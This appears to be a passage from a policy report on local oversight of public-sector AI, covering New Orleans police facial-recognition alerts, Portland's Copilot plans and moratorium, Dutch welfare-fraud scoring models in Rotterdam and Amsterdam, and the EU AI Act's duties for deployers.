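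Local politics has drawn attention to uses of AI that an inventory missed. In New York, cameras that read licence plates caused an intense backlash in Suffolk County, Ithaca, Newburgh and Saranac Lake. A state grant program had helped pay for such cameras, but the agency that runs it was not in the state inventory and told New York Focus that it does not track how grant recipients use AI.

Residents can't see a score on a caseworker's screen the way they can see a camera on a pole, though. Public records laws have the same limitation, since somebody has to suspect that a contract exists before requesting it. The public learned what the State Police used only because reporters searched contract records, and many counties have lost the newspaper that would have done this.

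Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chairs the New York City Council's technology committee, said that city agencies had for years been left "to guess their way through AI", according to the council. She was promoting her own bill, so she may have exaggerated. But if the council struggled to supervise agencies' software in a city with open meetings and more reporters than any other in America, a part-time council in a small county will probably find it harder.

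This evidence understates the effect of local democracy in one respect. When a department drops a purchase after a council member asks an awkward question, there is no scandal and often no news story, and nobody knows how often this happens.

Home rule is a stronger argument against a state choosing a city's software than against a state requiring the city to publish a list of it. The list may be short. Federal agencies with under 1,000 employees that reported any AI in 2025 averaged about five uses each, according to Brookings. If a small county has a similar number, one employee could probably describe them in a few days, and the county could limit full assessments to software that affects benefits, policing or child welfare. Council members and residents could use the list to decide what to ask about.

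California does not require its counties to inventory their automated systems, so the news outlet CalMatters is, according to Stocktonia, compiling its own inventory of the systems that state and local agencies use.

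## Local police in the United States: New Orleans and Portland

Most American cities do not have to publish a list of the AI they use, but a 2022 New Orleans ordinance requires the city's police to report their use of facial recognition to the city council every quarter. For about two years, officers also received face matches from a private camera network, and the department left these matches out of its reports.

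### What the 2022 ordinance allows

New Orleans had earlier banned facial recognition outright. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the council passed the ban a month after the outlet reported that police had been using the software despite years of denials. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that Mayor LaToya Cantrell later sought to reverse the ban. The 2022 ordinance let police use the technology within limits.

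Biometric Update describes fairly strict limits on police use of facial recognition. Officers may use it only to investigate a violent crime that has already happened, and only with a still image. They send the image to the Louisiana State Analytical and Fusion Exchange, a state centre where agencies share intelligence. Each search needs two reviews, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The ordinance prohibits live surveillance and automated alerts. It also bars the police from soliciting alerts from outside providers, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local anti-crime group.

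The quarterly reports give the council a form of patrol oversight, because members do not have to wait for a complaint. But the police write the reports, so the council learns about a search only if the police classify it as one.

### From a private camera to an officer's phone

Project NOLA is a nonprofit with an office at the University of New Orleans. Bryan Lagarde, a former city police officer, runs it. According to Newser, the group has a network of more than 5,000 cameras, about 200 of which can recognise faces, but it has no formal contract with the city. Many of the cameras are at private businesses, but the police department also let the group put some on city property.

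The cameras scanned people on the street, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. The watchlist photographs came from sources such as mugshots, driver's licences and social media, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo, a student newspaper. When the software found a possible match, an app sent the person's name and location to the phones of officers, who could then make an arrest. In Edmonton's trial, by contrast, officers on the street never saw the matches.

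Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer of the *Washington Post* revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) repeats the *Post*'s view that this was probably the first live system of its kind in a major American city. Officers had used it since early 2023, and it had contributed to dozens of arrests. eWeek reported that Project NOLA claimed a role in 34.

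Four of the people arrested were charged with nonviolent crimes, for which the ordinance would not have allowed even a search with a still image. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that nobody told the people arrested that facial recognition had played a part. A defence lawyer who does not know about a match cannot ask how reliable it was.

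It is hard to judge the accuracy of the alerts from the number of arrests without knowing how many alerts were wrong. After the story came out, the police began a formal investigation into how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed, how often the matches were wrong and whether the practice broke the ordinance. The council might have been able to ask these questions two years earlier if the alerts had appeared in the quarterly reports.

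### A pause that may not have been complete

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April 2025, a month before the story and about two months after the *Post* began requesting records. She says one of her captains had raised the problem. She told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025) that she would not allow real-time alerts "until we know we are within the law".

Lagarde says he was open about using facial recognition from the start, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* He argues that the system works and that pausing it can cost lives. On 1 January 2025, a man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street, and footage from Project NOLA helped officers track him and confirm that he had acted alone. In May, ten inmates escaped from the local jail. The network detected two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alarm,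 and police soon caught both.

Biometric Update reported that Kirkpatrick cited both incidents when she asked a council committee to permit live alerts. A camera that recognises an escaped prisoner can find him far sooner than an officer who has to send a photograph to a state centre. But these were exceptional emergencies, and a city could allow live searches for escaped prisoners without keeping a permanent watchlist of everyone wanted for theft. The jail escape is also an odd example of the harm done by the pause, because it happened about a month after the pause began, and Project NOLA evidently still had some way to pass on what its cameras detected.

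Later records suggest that individual officers kept using the network too. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, describes emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. As late as November 2025, officers were sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to locate. One officer wanted video of a man from before a robbery, to show him wearing a particular bag. On 5 November, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account and expected the department to be back on the system soon, following a visit from Kirkpatrick.

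Wollenweber says the department never ordered its officers to stop. He has received no records from after November, so the emails don't show what officers did in 2026.

He also filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs. The department dismissed the complaints because it said that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the ordinance, which approves only one method, sending a photograph to an outside body and asking for a search. If asking someone else does not count as use, the approved searches would not count either, and the police would have almost nothing to report.

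### What the council has done since

In summer 2025 the council considered legalizing the arrangement. *Project Dystopia*, Agaro's (2025) analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, identifies the draft as Ordinance 35,137. Biometric Update reported that it would have let either the police or an outside operator watch public spaces live and send automated alerts. The draft would also have prohibited using the data for immigration enforcement or against people seeking abortions.

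The council postponed its discussion several times, and in August 2025 the sponsor, who was running for mayor, withdrew the draft. His campaign said the draft needed "further study on impacts". The council's prohibition on live alerts remains in place, but the council has not settled whether the emailed requests count as use.

In August 2026 the New Orleans City Council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The next month the city refused to join a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing, Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*. Residents will be able to read the drone reports, and a drone is easier to notice than an email, but the council will again rely on the police to count their own flights.

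### When a private partner does the work

A rule written for a city department may not cover a private partner that does the same work. Project NOLA chose where to put cameras, kept the list of suspects and monitored the footage, according to Bolts, a magazine that covers local government and criminal justice. If the police had done this themselves, the 2022 ordinance would have prohibited the live matching, and residents could have requested records about the rest of the work.

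The ordinance restricted what officers could do with the nonprofit's alerts, and the ACLU of Louisiana says the arrangement broke it. But the ordinance gave the city no control over the nonprofit. Wollenweber found no formal process for adding people to the watchlist. When an arrested person seemed to belong to a gang, he says, staff looked up the person's associates on social media and added their pictures to the list. He also found shared passwords, and videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open. These findings come from one critic. An auditor would normally check such things, but the city had no contract that gave an auditor the right to do so.

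Open-records law does not cover Project NOLA either. Wollenweber could read its emails with officers only because the police department had copies. If officers had made all their requests by phone, he might have found no record of them.

The best argument for leaving such arrangements alone is that police have always accepted help from the public. A hotel guard who recognises a fugitive from the news can call the police, and no sensible council would forbid it. Project NOLA could say that it does the same thing more effectively, but it checks thousands of people a day against a list of suspects, and officers have accounts on its system.

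A council could let police accept occasional tips from anyone but require a written agreement before they receive regular automated alerts. The agreement could give the city the right to inspect the watchlist and the error rate, and require the police to report each alert they act on.

A city can also regulate the private party directly. Since January 2021, Portland, Oregon's *Title 34 Digital Justice* has prohibited private entities from using facial recognition in places of public accommodation, which are broadly businesses open to the public. This would probably stop a Portland hotel from scanning faces in its lobby, but it may not cover a camera that a nonprofit points at a public street.

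### Portland's plans for Copilot

Portland has also been strict with its police. In April 2026 the city approved Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text, for its employees but explicitly excluded the Police Bureau. *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026), published in the newspaper Street Roots on 28 October, reported that police and city technology staff had held at least eight meetings about Copilot between May and September.

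Kaye obtained the meeting records through a public records request. At a late August meeting on funding, participants concluded that "Copilot at Police is feasible" and planned to "pilot, test and validate" its use. More than 1,000 people in the police bureau could eventually have access. The city's technology bureau planned to pay for the first full year, and the group intended to deploy Copilot fully after evaluating a possible pilot.

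None of this shows that an officer used Copilot. Planning a test does not breach a ban on use, and a careful department would want to know the costs and risks before asking the city to lift the ban. Mike Benner, a Police Bureau spokesman, told Kaye that the work was in a discovery phase and that the bureau wanted to know whether Copilot could help it work more efficiently while short of staff.

The secrecy is harder to defend. When Kaye's article appeared, the bureau was asking the public to comment on its policy for trials of new technology, but residents did not know that staff had spent months preparing a particular trial. If they had known, they might have asked useful questions about it. Kaye points to Britain, where officers' use of Copilot in criminal investigations has already led to official allegations of misuse.

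Portland spokesperson Alison Perkins told OPB that the city reviews every new AI tool before adopting it, with more oversight and safeguards for riskier tools (*Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software*, 2026). *Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the city is now evaluating the conditions under which police could use Copilot. The review could end the ban, which may be reasonable if the city sets good conditions and publishes them.

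### A proposed moratorium

Jamie Dunphy, the president of Portland's city council, doubts that all bureaus apply the city's rules consistently. Less than three weeks after the Street Roots article, he announced a proposal to pause buying and adopting new AI across city government. His stated reasons were broader and included residents' privacy and civil rights.

The pause would last until the end of 2027 unless the council extended it. It could end sooner if the council passed AI legislation and the city certified that its new data and privacy office was working, but that office does not yet have a director. Existing contracts could run to the end of their terms. Cybersecurity tools and basic functions such as spam filters would be exempt.

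The police are already piloting one AI tool that searches suspects' phones and online profiles for child sexual abuse material. Dunphy said the pilot could continue but not expand to areas such as retail theft, according to Focal News' *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026). The police chief, Bob Day, responded that the bureau wanted to balance innovation with accountability and public trust.

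The moratorium would matter for Copilot because the present ban is an administrative decision that city staff can revise after their review. If a pause were written into the city code, only the council could lift it early. The moratorium would also stop useful projects in bureaus that have done nothing wrong, such as a program that OPB says the city is exploring to help people apply for building permits.

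The council spent nearly an hour on the proposal on 2 December, according to the timings in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). The site's short summary of the meeting covers votes on council procedure but not what happened to the moratorium.

### If a federal agency used the same tools

The FBI sets security rules for agencies that handle criminal justice data. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026), a retired public safety lieutenant, reports that he searched the June 2026 version and found no rule on generative AI. He also looked for state rules on police use of shadow AI, meaning AI tools that a department hasn't approved, such as a free chatbot on an officer's own phone. He found only internal rules at two state police agencies and general guidance for state employees, so most local departments have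 only the rules they write themselves.

A federal law enforcement agency would have to follow the White House memo M-25-21 and, unless an exception applied, list both tools in its yearly inventory. The memo's safeguards for high-impact AI would also very likely apply to live face matching, because an alert can lead directly to an arrest. Few of these requirements would probably apply to Copilot if staff used it to shorten emails, but more would apply if its summary of a witness statement became a principal basis for charging someone.

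The two cities have stricter written rules than the federal government. New Orleans prohibits live alerts and Portland bars its police from using Copilot, whereas a federal agency could use both tools once it had met the memo's requirements. But federal oversight has an advantage because an inspector general can look for systems that an agency left off its list, while the New Orleans council had only the information its police department chose to report.

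It is less clear whether federal law enforcement has followed its own rules, since the departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update around the April 2026 deadline. The inventory also might not have exposed an arrangement like the one in New Orleans, because a federal agent could likewise email a photograph to a private group, and her agency might decide that this was not a use of AI.

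### Somerville's draft and the problem of enforcement

Other councils are also writing rules. In November 2026, councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance on the city's use of AI. It would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*).

Neighbouring Boston has already struggled to enforce such a rule. A 2021 ordinance requires its police to get the city council's permission before they acquire or use surveillance technology. Police repeatedly went ahead without permission, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). In September 2026, Councillor Ben Weber filed amendments meant to stop this, and all but one of his colleagues signed on. Such broad support suggests that the council cares about the rule, but its support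 for the original ordinance did not make the police comply.

Somerville's ban on AI-written reports would be harder to enforce than Boston's rule. A department that buys cameras leaves invoices, and people eventually see the cameras, but an officer who pastes her notes into a chatbot on her own phone and copies out the result leaves almost no trace in the city's records. The first person able to notice would be the supervisor who reads the report, and he works for the department the rule is meant to restrain. The council could hold a hearing or cut the department's budget, but only after somebody told it about the problem.

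Courts might do better, because officers often have to testify about what they wrote. Washington State's AI task force has recommended that officers attest that they reviewed any AI-assisted report for accuracy, and an office of New York's attorney general wants police reports to disclose AI use. Somerville could adapt this by having officers sign a statement that they wrote each report without AI. A defence lawyer could then ask the officer about it under oath, so at least one person outside the department would have a reason to check.

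## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands: one national system and two cities

The Netherlands allows a closer comparison between levels of government than the American cases do. The national government and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam each used software to choose whom to investigate for welfare fraud or mistakes. A court stopped the national system in February 2020. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, and Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot in 2023.

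Dutch municipalities run social assistance, the benefit for people without enough other income. Their investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, where they reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom. Cities have cut or ended people's benefits, or demanded large repayments, over small errors. An investigation can be distressing even for someone who has done nothing wrong.

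### The national system

The national system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), linked records held by different public bodies. Under the procedure described in the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020), two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. They could supply data from 17 categories, including tax, property, debts, housing, education and pensions.

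An agency called the Inlichtingenbureau replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a possible hit. One warning sign was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. The agency then restored the names behind the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who deserved a "risk report", a notice that someone was worth investigating. The minister could keep a report for up to two years, and nobody told the person about it unless they asked.

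Cities were among the bodies that could request a SyRI project, and at least two of the five projects launched after 2015 were in Rotterdam. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

A coalition sued the state over SyRI in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised the system in a brief to the court, according to the American Society of International Law. The court ruled the claims of the client council and the two writers inadmissible, so the case succeeded through organised groups with lawyers and a mandate to defend the public.

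The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to interfere with private life only if doing so is necessary and proportionate. It accepted much of the government's argument, writing that fraud undermines support for social security and that the state should use new technology against it. It also rejected the coalition's argument that tougher checks on new applications would make SyRI unnecessary.

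The law failed in court because its safeguards were too weak. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people whose data the model used could check whether the indicators were valid or whether the model was linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The inspectorate's analysts looked for false hits, but their method was also secret.

No independent reviewer checked in advance whether a project as a whole was proportionate. Each participating body judged only whether its own data was necessary. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the privacy effects of the law as a whole, but did not assess those of each project.

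The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding but kept the section that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. It also stated that risk profiling does not in itself violate Article 8. Earlier Dutch rulings had allowed authorities to select people for checks by comparing a limited set of data, using profiles with an objective justification. A city with its own model could therefore argue that the judgment was about a different kind of system.

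### How Rotterdam scored its residents

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting firm Accenture and started using it in 2017. The city had about 30,000 welfare recipients. The model gave each one a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year.

The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of a sequence of 500 small decision trees. Each tree assigned a person a number based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to give the score.

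It drew on 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship, how often she had emailed the city, whether she played sports, and caseworkers' comments on her appearance.

The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, labelling each as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label included honest mistakes. Some of these people came from random samples, but others came from anonymous tips or from themed investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more violations than other methods and concerned women more often, the model could learn to associate women with fraud only because of how the city had selected people to investigate.

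The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age affected scores more than any other variable.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken any rule. If "50% more accurate" means that the model found violations one and a half times as often, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 cases instead of 210. The other 685 people would be investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, called the model "essentially random guessing". That slightly understates its accuracy on these figures, but 105 extra cases is a modest gain for a model that uses 315 variables about people's private lives.

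### The city's own auditors

Rotterdam's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reports to the city council. In April 2021 it published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a study of the city's algorithms. The auditors found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, had nobody with overall responsibility for them, and did not evaluate whether an algorithm worked better than the method it replaced.

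The auditors' main example was the welfare model. They could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and a recipient called in for a review could not find out what part the algorithm had played. They also warned that the model used low literacy, which could stand in for other characteristics, such as ethnic background. The city executive accepted all six of their recommendations.

Two members of the national parliament quickly asked questions about the audit, on 16 April (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021). Three days later FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), which had both been involved in the SyRI case, wrote to Rotterdam's council. They asked it to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether, and how, the city could do so lawfully.

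Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. The audit may well have prompted this, but the city said it stopped because its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. Yet the city confirmed that it had never used a bias-testing script that came with the model's code. It may have tested for bias in some other way, but it is unclear how thoroughly.

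Press coverage of the tests described below appeared in March 2023, nearly two years after the suspension. Some accounts, including the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), nevertheless credit that coverage with forcing the city to stop.

The audit also had a longer-term effect on how the city is organised. In July 2021 the city planned to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). The board, a panel of academics called the Algoritmeadviesraad, began work in August 2022. The city council later asked the auditors to look again, and their second report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

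### How journalists tested the model

The auditors had warned that the model could be biased, but their summary includes no measurement of the bias. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED measured it in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. Faced with possible court action, the city also handed over the trained model.

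The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. But it had accidentally left real records, without names, in the code of the file that displayed the charts. The most thorough outside test of a Dutch city's welfare model depended on this mistake and on the city's cooperation.

To isolate the effect of a single characteristic, the journalists made copies of the data that differed only in that respect. In one copy everybody was a man, for example, and in the other everybody was a woman. They ran both through the model and counted how many people scored above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top tenth of scores in the original data. They found that:

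- the model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man;
- it flagged about 2.2 times as many when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch;
- it gave higher scores to younger people, with age alone moving the average from 0.45 to 0.559;
- it flagged a hypothetical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. Changing the data to give everyone one child raised the high-risk rate by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the overrepresentation came from traits that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

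These results show which people the model gave higher risk scores, but not whether it made more errors about them, because the city withheld the fraud labels the journalists needed to compare error rates. If young people did break the rules more often, even an accurate model would give them higher scores. Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a small child. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the overall findings and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

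### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, and its officials knew about the earlier scandals. In the worst one, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly with the help of an algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

Smart Check screened new applications instead of scoring existing recipients. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model whose predictions are easier to trace than most, and gave it 15 variables. These included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, but not age, gender or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did, and save €2.4 million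 a year.

Amsterdam then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Rotterdam had not run such a test. The figures below, which Amsterdam later gave to Lighthouse Reports, are for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
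| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

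No model that makes mistakes can satisfy all these definitions if the groups really differ in how often an investigation is justified. Suppose that 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people apply, and that investigation is justified for 50 of the first group and 60 of the second. A model finds 70% of these cases in each group and wrongly flags 30% of everybody else:

- Dutch applicants: 35 rightly flagged and 15 wrongly, so 30% of those flagged are innocent;
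- non-Dutch applicants: 42 rightly flagged and 12 wrongly, so 22% of those flagged are innocent.

The model has the same error rates for both groups, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant is less reliable. Adjusting the model to fix this would make the error rates unequal. The 50 and the 60 are also uncertain in practice because they rest on staff judgments, which may be biased.

Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few governments do before they automate. The model tended to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

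To correct the model, the city changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. However, the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened.

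### The objections of the Participation Council

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

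Its reasons concerned discrimination, privacy and democratic control, according to a summary by the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the pilot. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot began and years after work had started.

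Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that reweighting the data by nationality might make the model fair to migrants on average while it still discriminated against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The more finely a city divides its residents, the fewer cases it has in each group to test for this discrimination.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

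The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

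The account on the city's research platform is more favourable: the model appeared to outperform the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which would have been the best way to compare the two methods.

Some of the reversal could be chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. That difference of 18 people could easily be due to chance. But the city had promised to continue the project only if it could rule out discrimination, so the uncertainty did not help. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023.

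The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this troubling. So does Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, who asks why governments hold software to a higher standard than people. The question is fair, but a caseworker's bias is easier to limit to the cases she handles.

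Others think fixing the model was the wrong goal. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes risk profiling as a smokescreen for structural discrimination. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to assistance who had not applied.

In December 2023, weeks after the pilot ended, the city executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). There is no evidence that the Participation Council's objections to Smart Check were the reason. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), the advisory council that replaced it has at most twelve seats, and clients or their organisations hold at least six of them.

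### Whether the SyRI judgment reached the cities

Rotterdam kept scoring welfare recipients for more than a year after the judgment. Lighthouse Reports tested the version of the city's model used in 2020 and 2021. Much of the court's criticism would have applied to that version, because recipients could not see how it worked and nobody independent had approved it in advance.

A legal gap does not explain this well. Bruins Slot (2022), then interior minister, told parliament that human rights, data protection, equal treatment and administrative law all applied to public bodies that use algorithms, but someone still had to apply those laws to Rotterdam. SyRI was easy to challenge in court because it had its own statute and the minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. Rotterdam residents who received a letter inviting them to a review had no way of knowing that a model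 had picked them.

Cities also had reasons to keep such tools. *Algoritmes en lokale overheden* (de Vries, 2021) points out that municipalities took on more social tasks in 2015, often with tight budgets, and that this pushed them towards data analysis. The national government did not set an example of restraint, since it had proposed a new data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI".

Ordinary data linking also continued. In November 2023 Groningen's ethics committee published advice on how the city checked benefits using data from the Inlichtingenbureau, the agency that had linked SyRI's files (Ethische Commissie Data en Technologie, *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in*, 2023). Such linking was lawful in principle because the court had objected to SyRI's scale and secrecy, not to all comparison of records.

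The judgment probably had some indirect influence. Two of the groups that brought the case soon used Rotterdam's audit against the city, and Amsterdam's openness about its variables addressed the court's main complaint. But the childcare scandal brought down the national government between the judgment and the audit, which would have made any city official more cautious. The judgment's effect is therefore very hard to separate from the scandal's.

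In 2021, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked whether residents had unequal legal protection when some municipalities renounced risk profiling and others continued it. When asked about a national inventory, a minister replied that they did not know whether other municipalities used Totta Data Lab, a supplier of fraud-detection software (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

### The register and the local audit offices

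The Netherlands now has a national Algorithm Register in which public bodies, including municipalities, describe their algorithms. The number of participating municipalities would show how widely cities have adopted the register, but little about what residents can learn from it. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, gives residents little useful information.

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic and spots suspect applications better than staff do. It does not mention what the pilot found or why the city stopped. The entry might therefore lead residents to think Amsterdam abandoned a tool that worked well, and officials in another city to build a similar one.

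Local audit offices have been more useful because they can examine what a city would rather not describe. The national Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) focused on central government in its first study of algorithms, then tested nine algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst*. Auditors in other cities have followed Rotterdam's in examining algorithms. Rekenkamer Den Haag's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) lists a completed study of algorithms in The Hague, and Rekenkamer Groningen wrote to its council about the subject in *Rekenkamerbrief verkenning algoritmen* (2024).

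The findings suggest that cities write policies more readily than they follow them. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of a city audit, reports that staff applied the city's guidelines inconsistently and mostly did not follow up on risks. The city council received only general information about algorithms. The auditors recommended more central control, less optional ethics assessments and a better register.

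A local auditor has clear advantages over a lawsuit. Rotterdam's audit office did not need a claimant who knew that a model had scored her, and it examined the whole organisation. But its report came out about four years after the city began using the model, by which time officials had probably investigated several thousand people. Its recommendations were not binding, and they worked because the city accepted them at a time when the childcare scandal had made it politically difficult to refuse.

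These audits also come from large cities. Zwartewaterland, a small eastern municipality, has an audit office with three members, according to Gemeente Zwartewaterland's *Verordening Rekenkamer Zwartewaterland 2024* (2024). Three people who must also examine roads, youth care and the budget are unlikely to analyse a model with 500 decision trees. They could still ask whether the municipality scores benefit recipients, which the EU AI Act may treat as a high-risk use, and whether it has compared the results with a random sample. Rotterdam's 21% figure came from such a sample, and nobody could have judged how little the model added without it.

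## The EU AI Act's duties for the organisations that use AI

When Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients, no AI law required the city to assess the risks to their rights, list the model publicly or tell them about it. The EU AI Act should eventually require any European town that does something similar to do all three. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems such as Rotterdam's were due to start in August 2026, but a few days beforehand the EU postponed them to December 2027.

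The Act covers towns because its definition of a deployer includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that uses AI (quoted in Gill-Pedro, 2025, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*). As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, whereas Canada's federal directive does not bind cities. If oversight of European towns is weak, the cause must be the Act's dates, exceptions or enforcement.

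### Which uses count as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and access to essential public services. (Products such as medical devices and lifts have their own list and a later deadline, August 2028.)

Annex III covers software that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not name welfare-fraud scores, but a score that selects people for an investigation, which may end their benefits, probably falls within this wording. A vendor could argue that the score only helps staff decide which files to open first. The European Commission's guidelines on classification may settle the question, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law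 firm Paul, Weiss.

A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Paul, Weiss notes that the draft guidelines treat this exception as narrow, and that it does not cover systems that profile people. Using personal data to estimate how likely someone is to commit fraud is profiling, so the exception should not cover a fraud score.

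This is self-classification, as in California, except that the vendor makes the choice and has to record it publicly. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for exempted systems, but lawmakers kept it after the EU's data protection authorities objected. Lawmakers also shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise the vendor's reasons.

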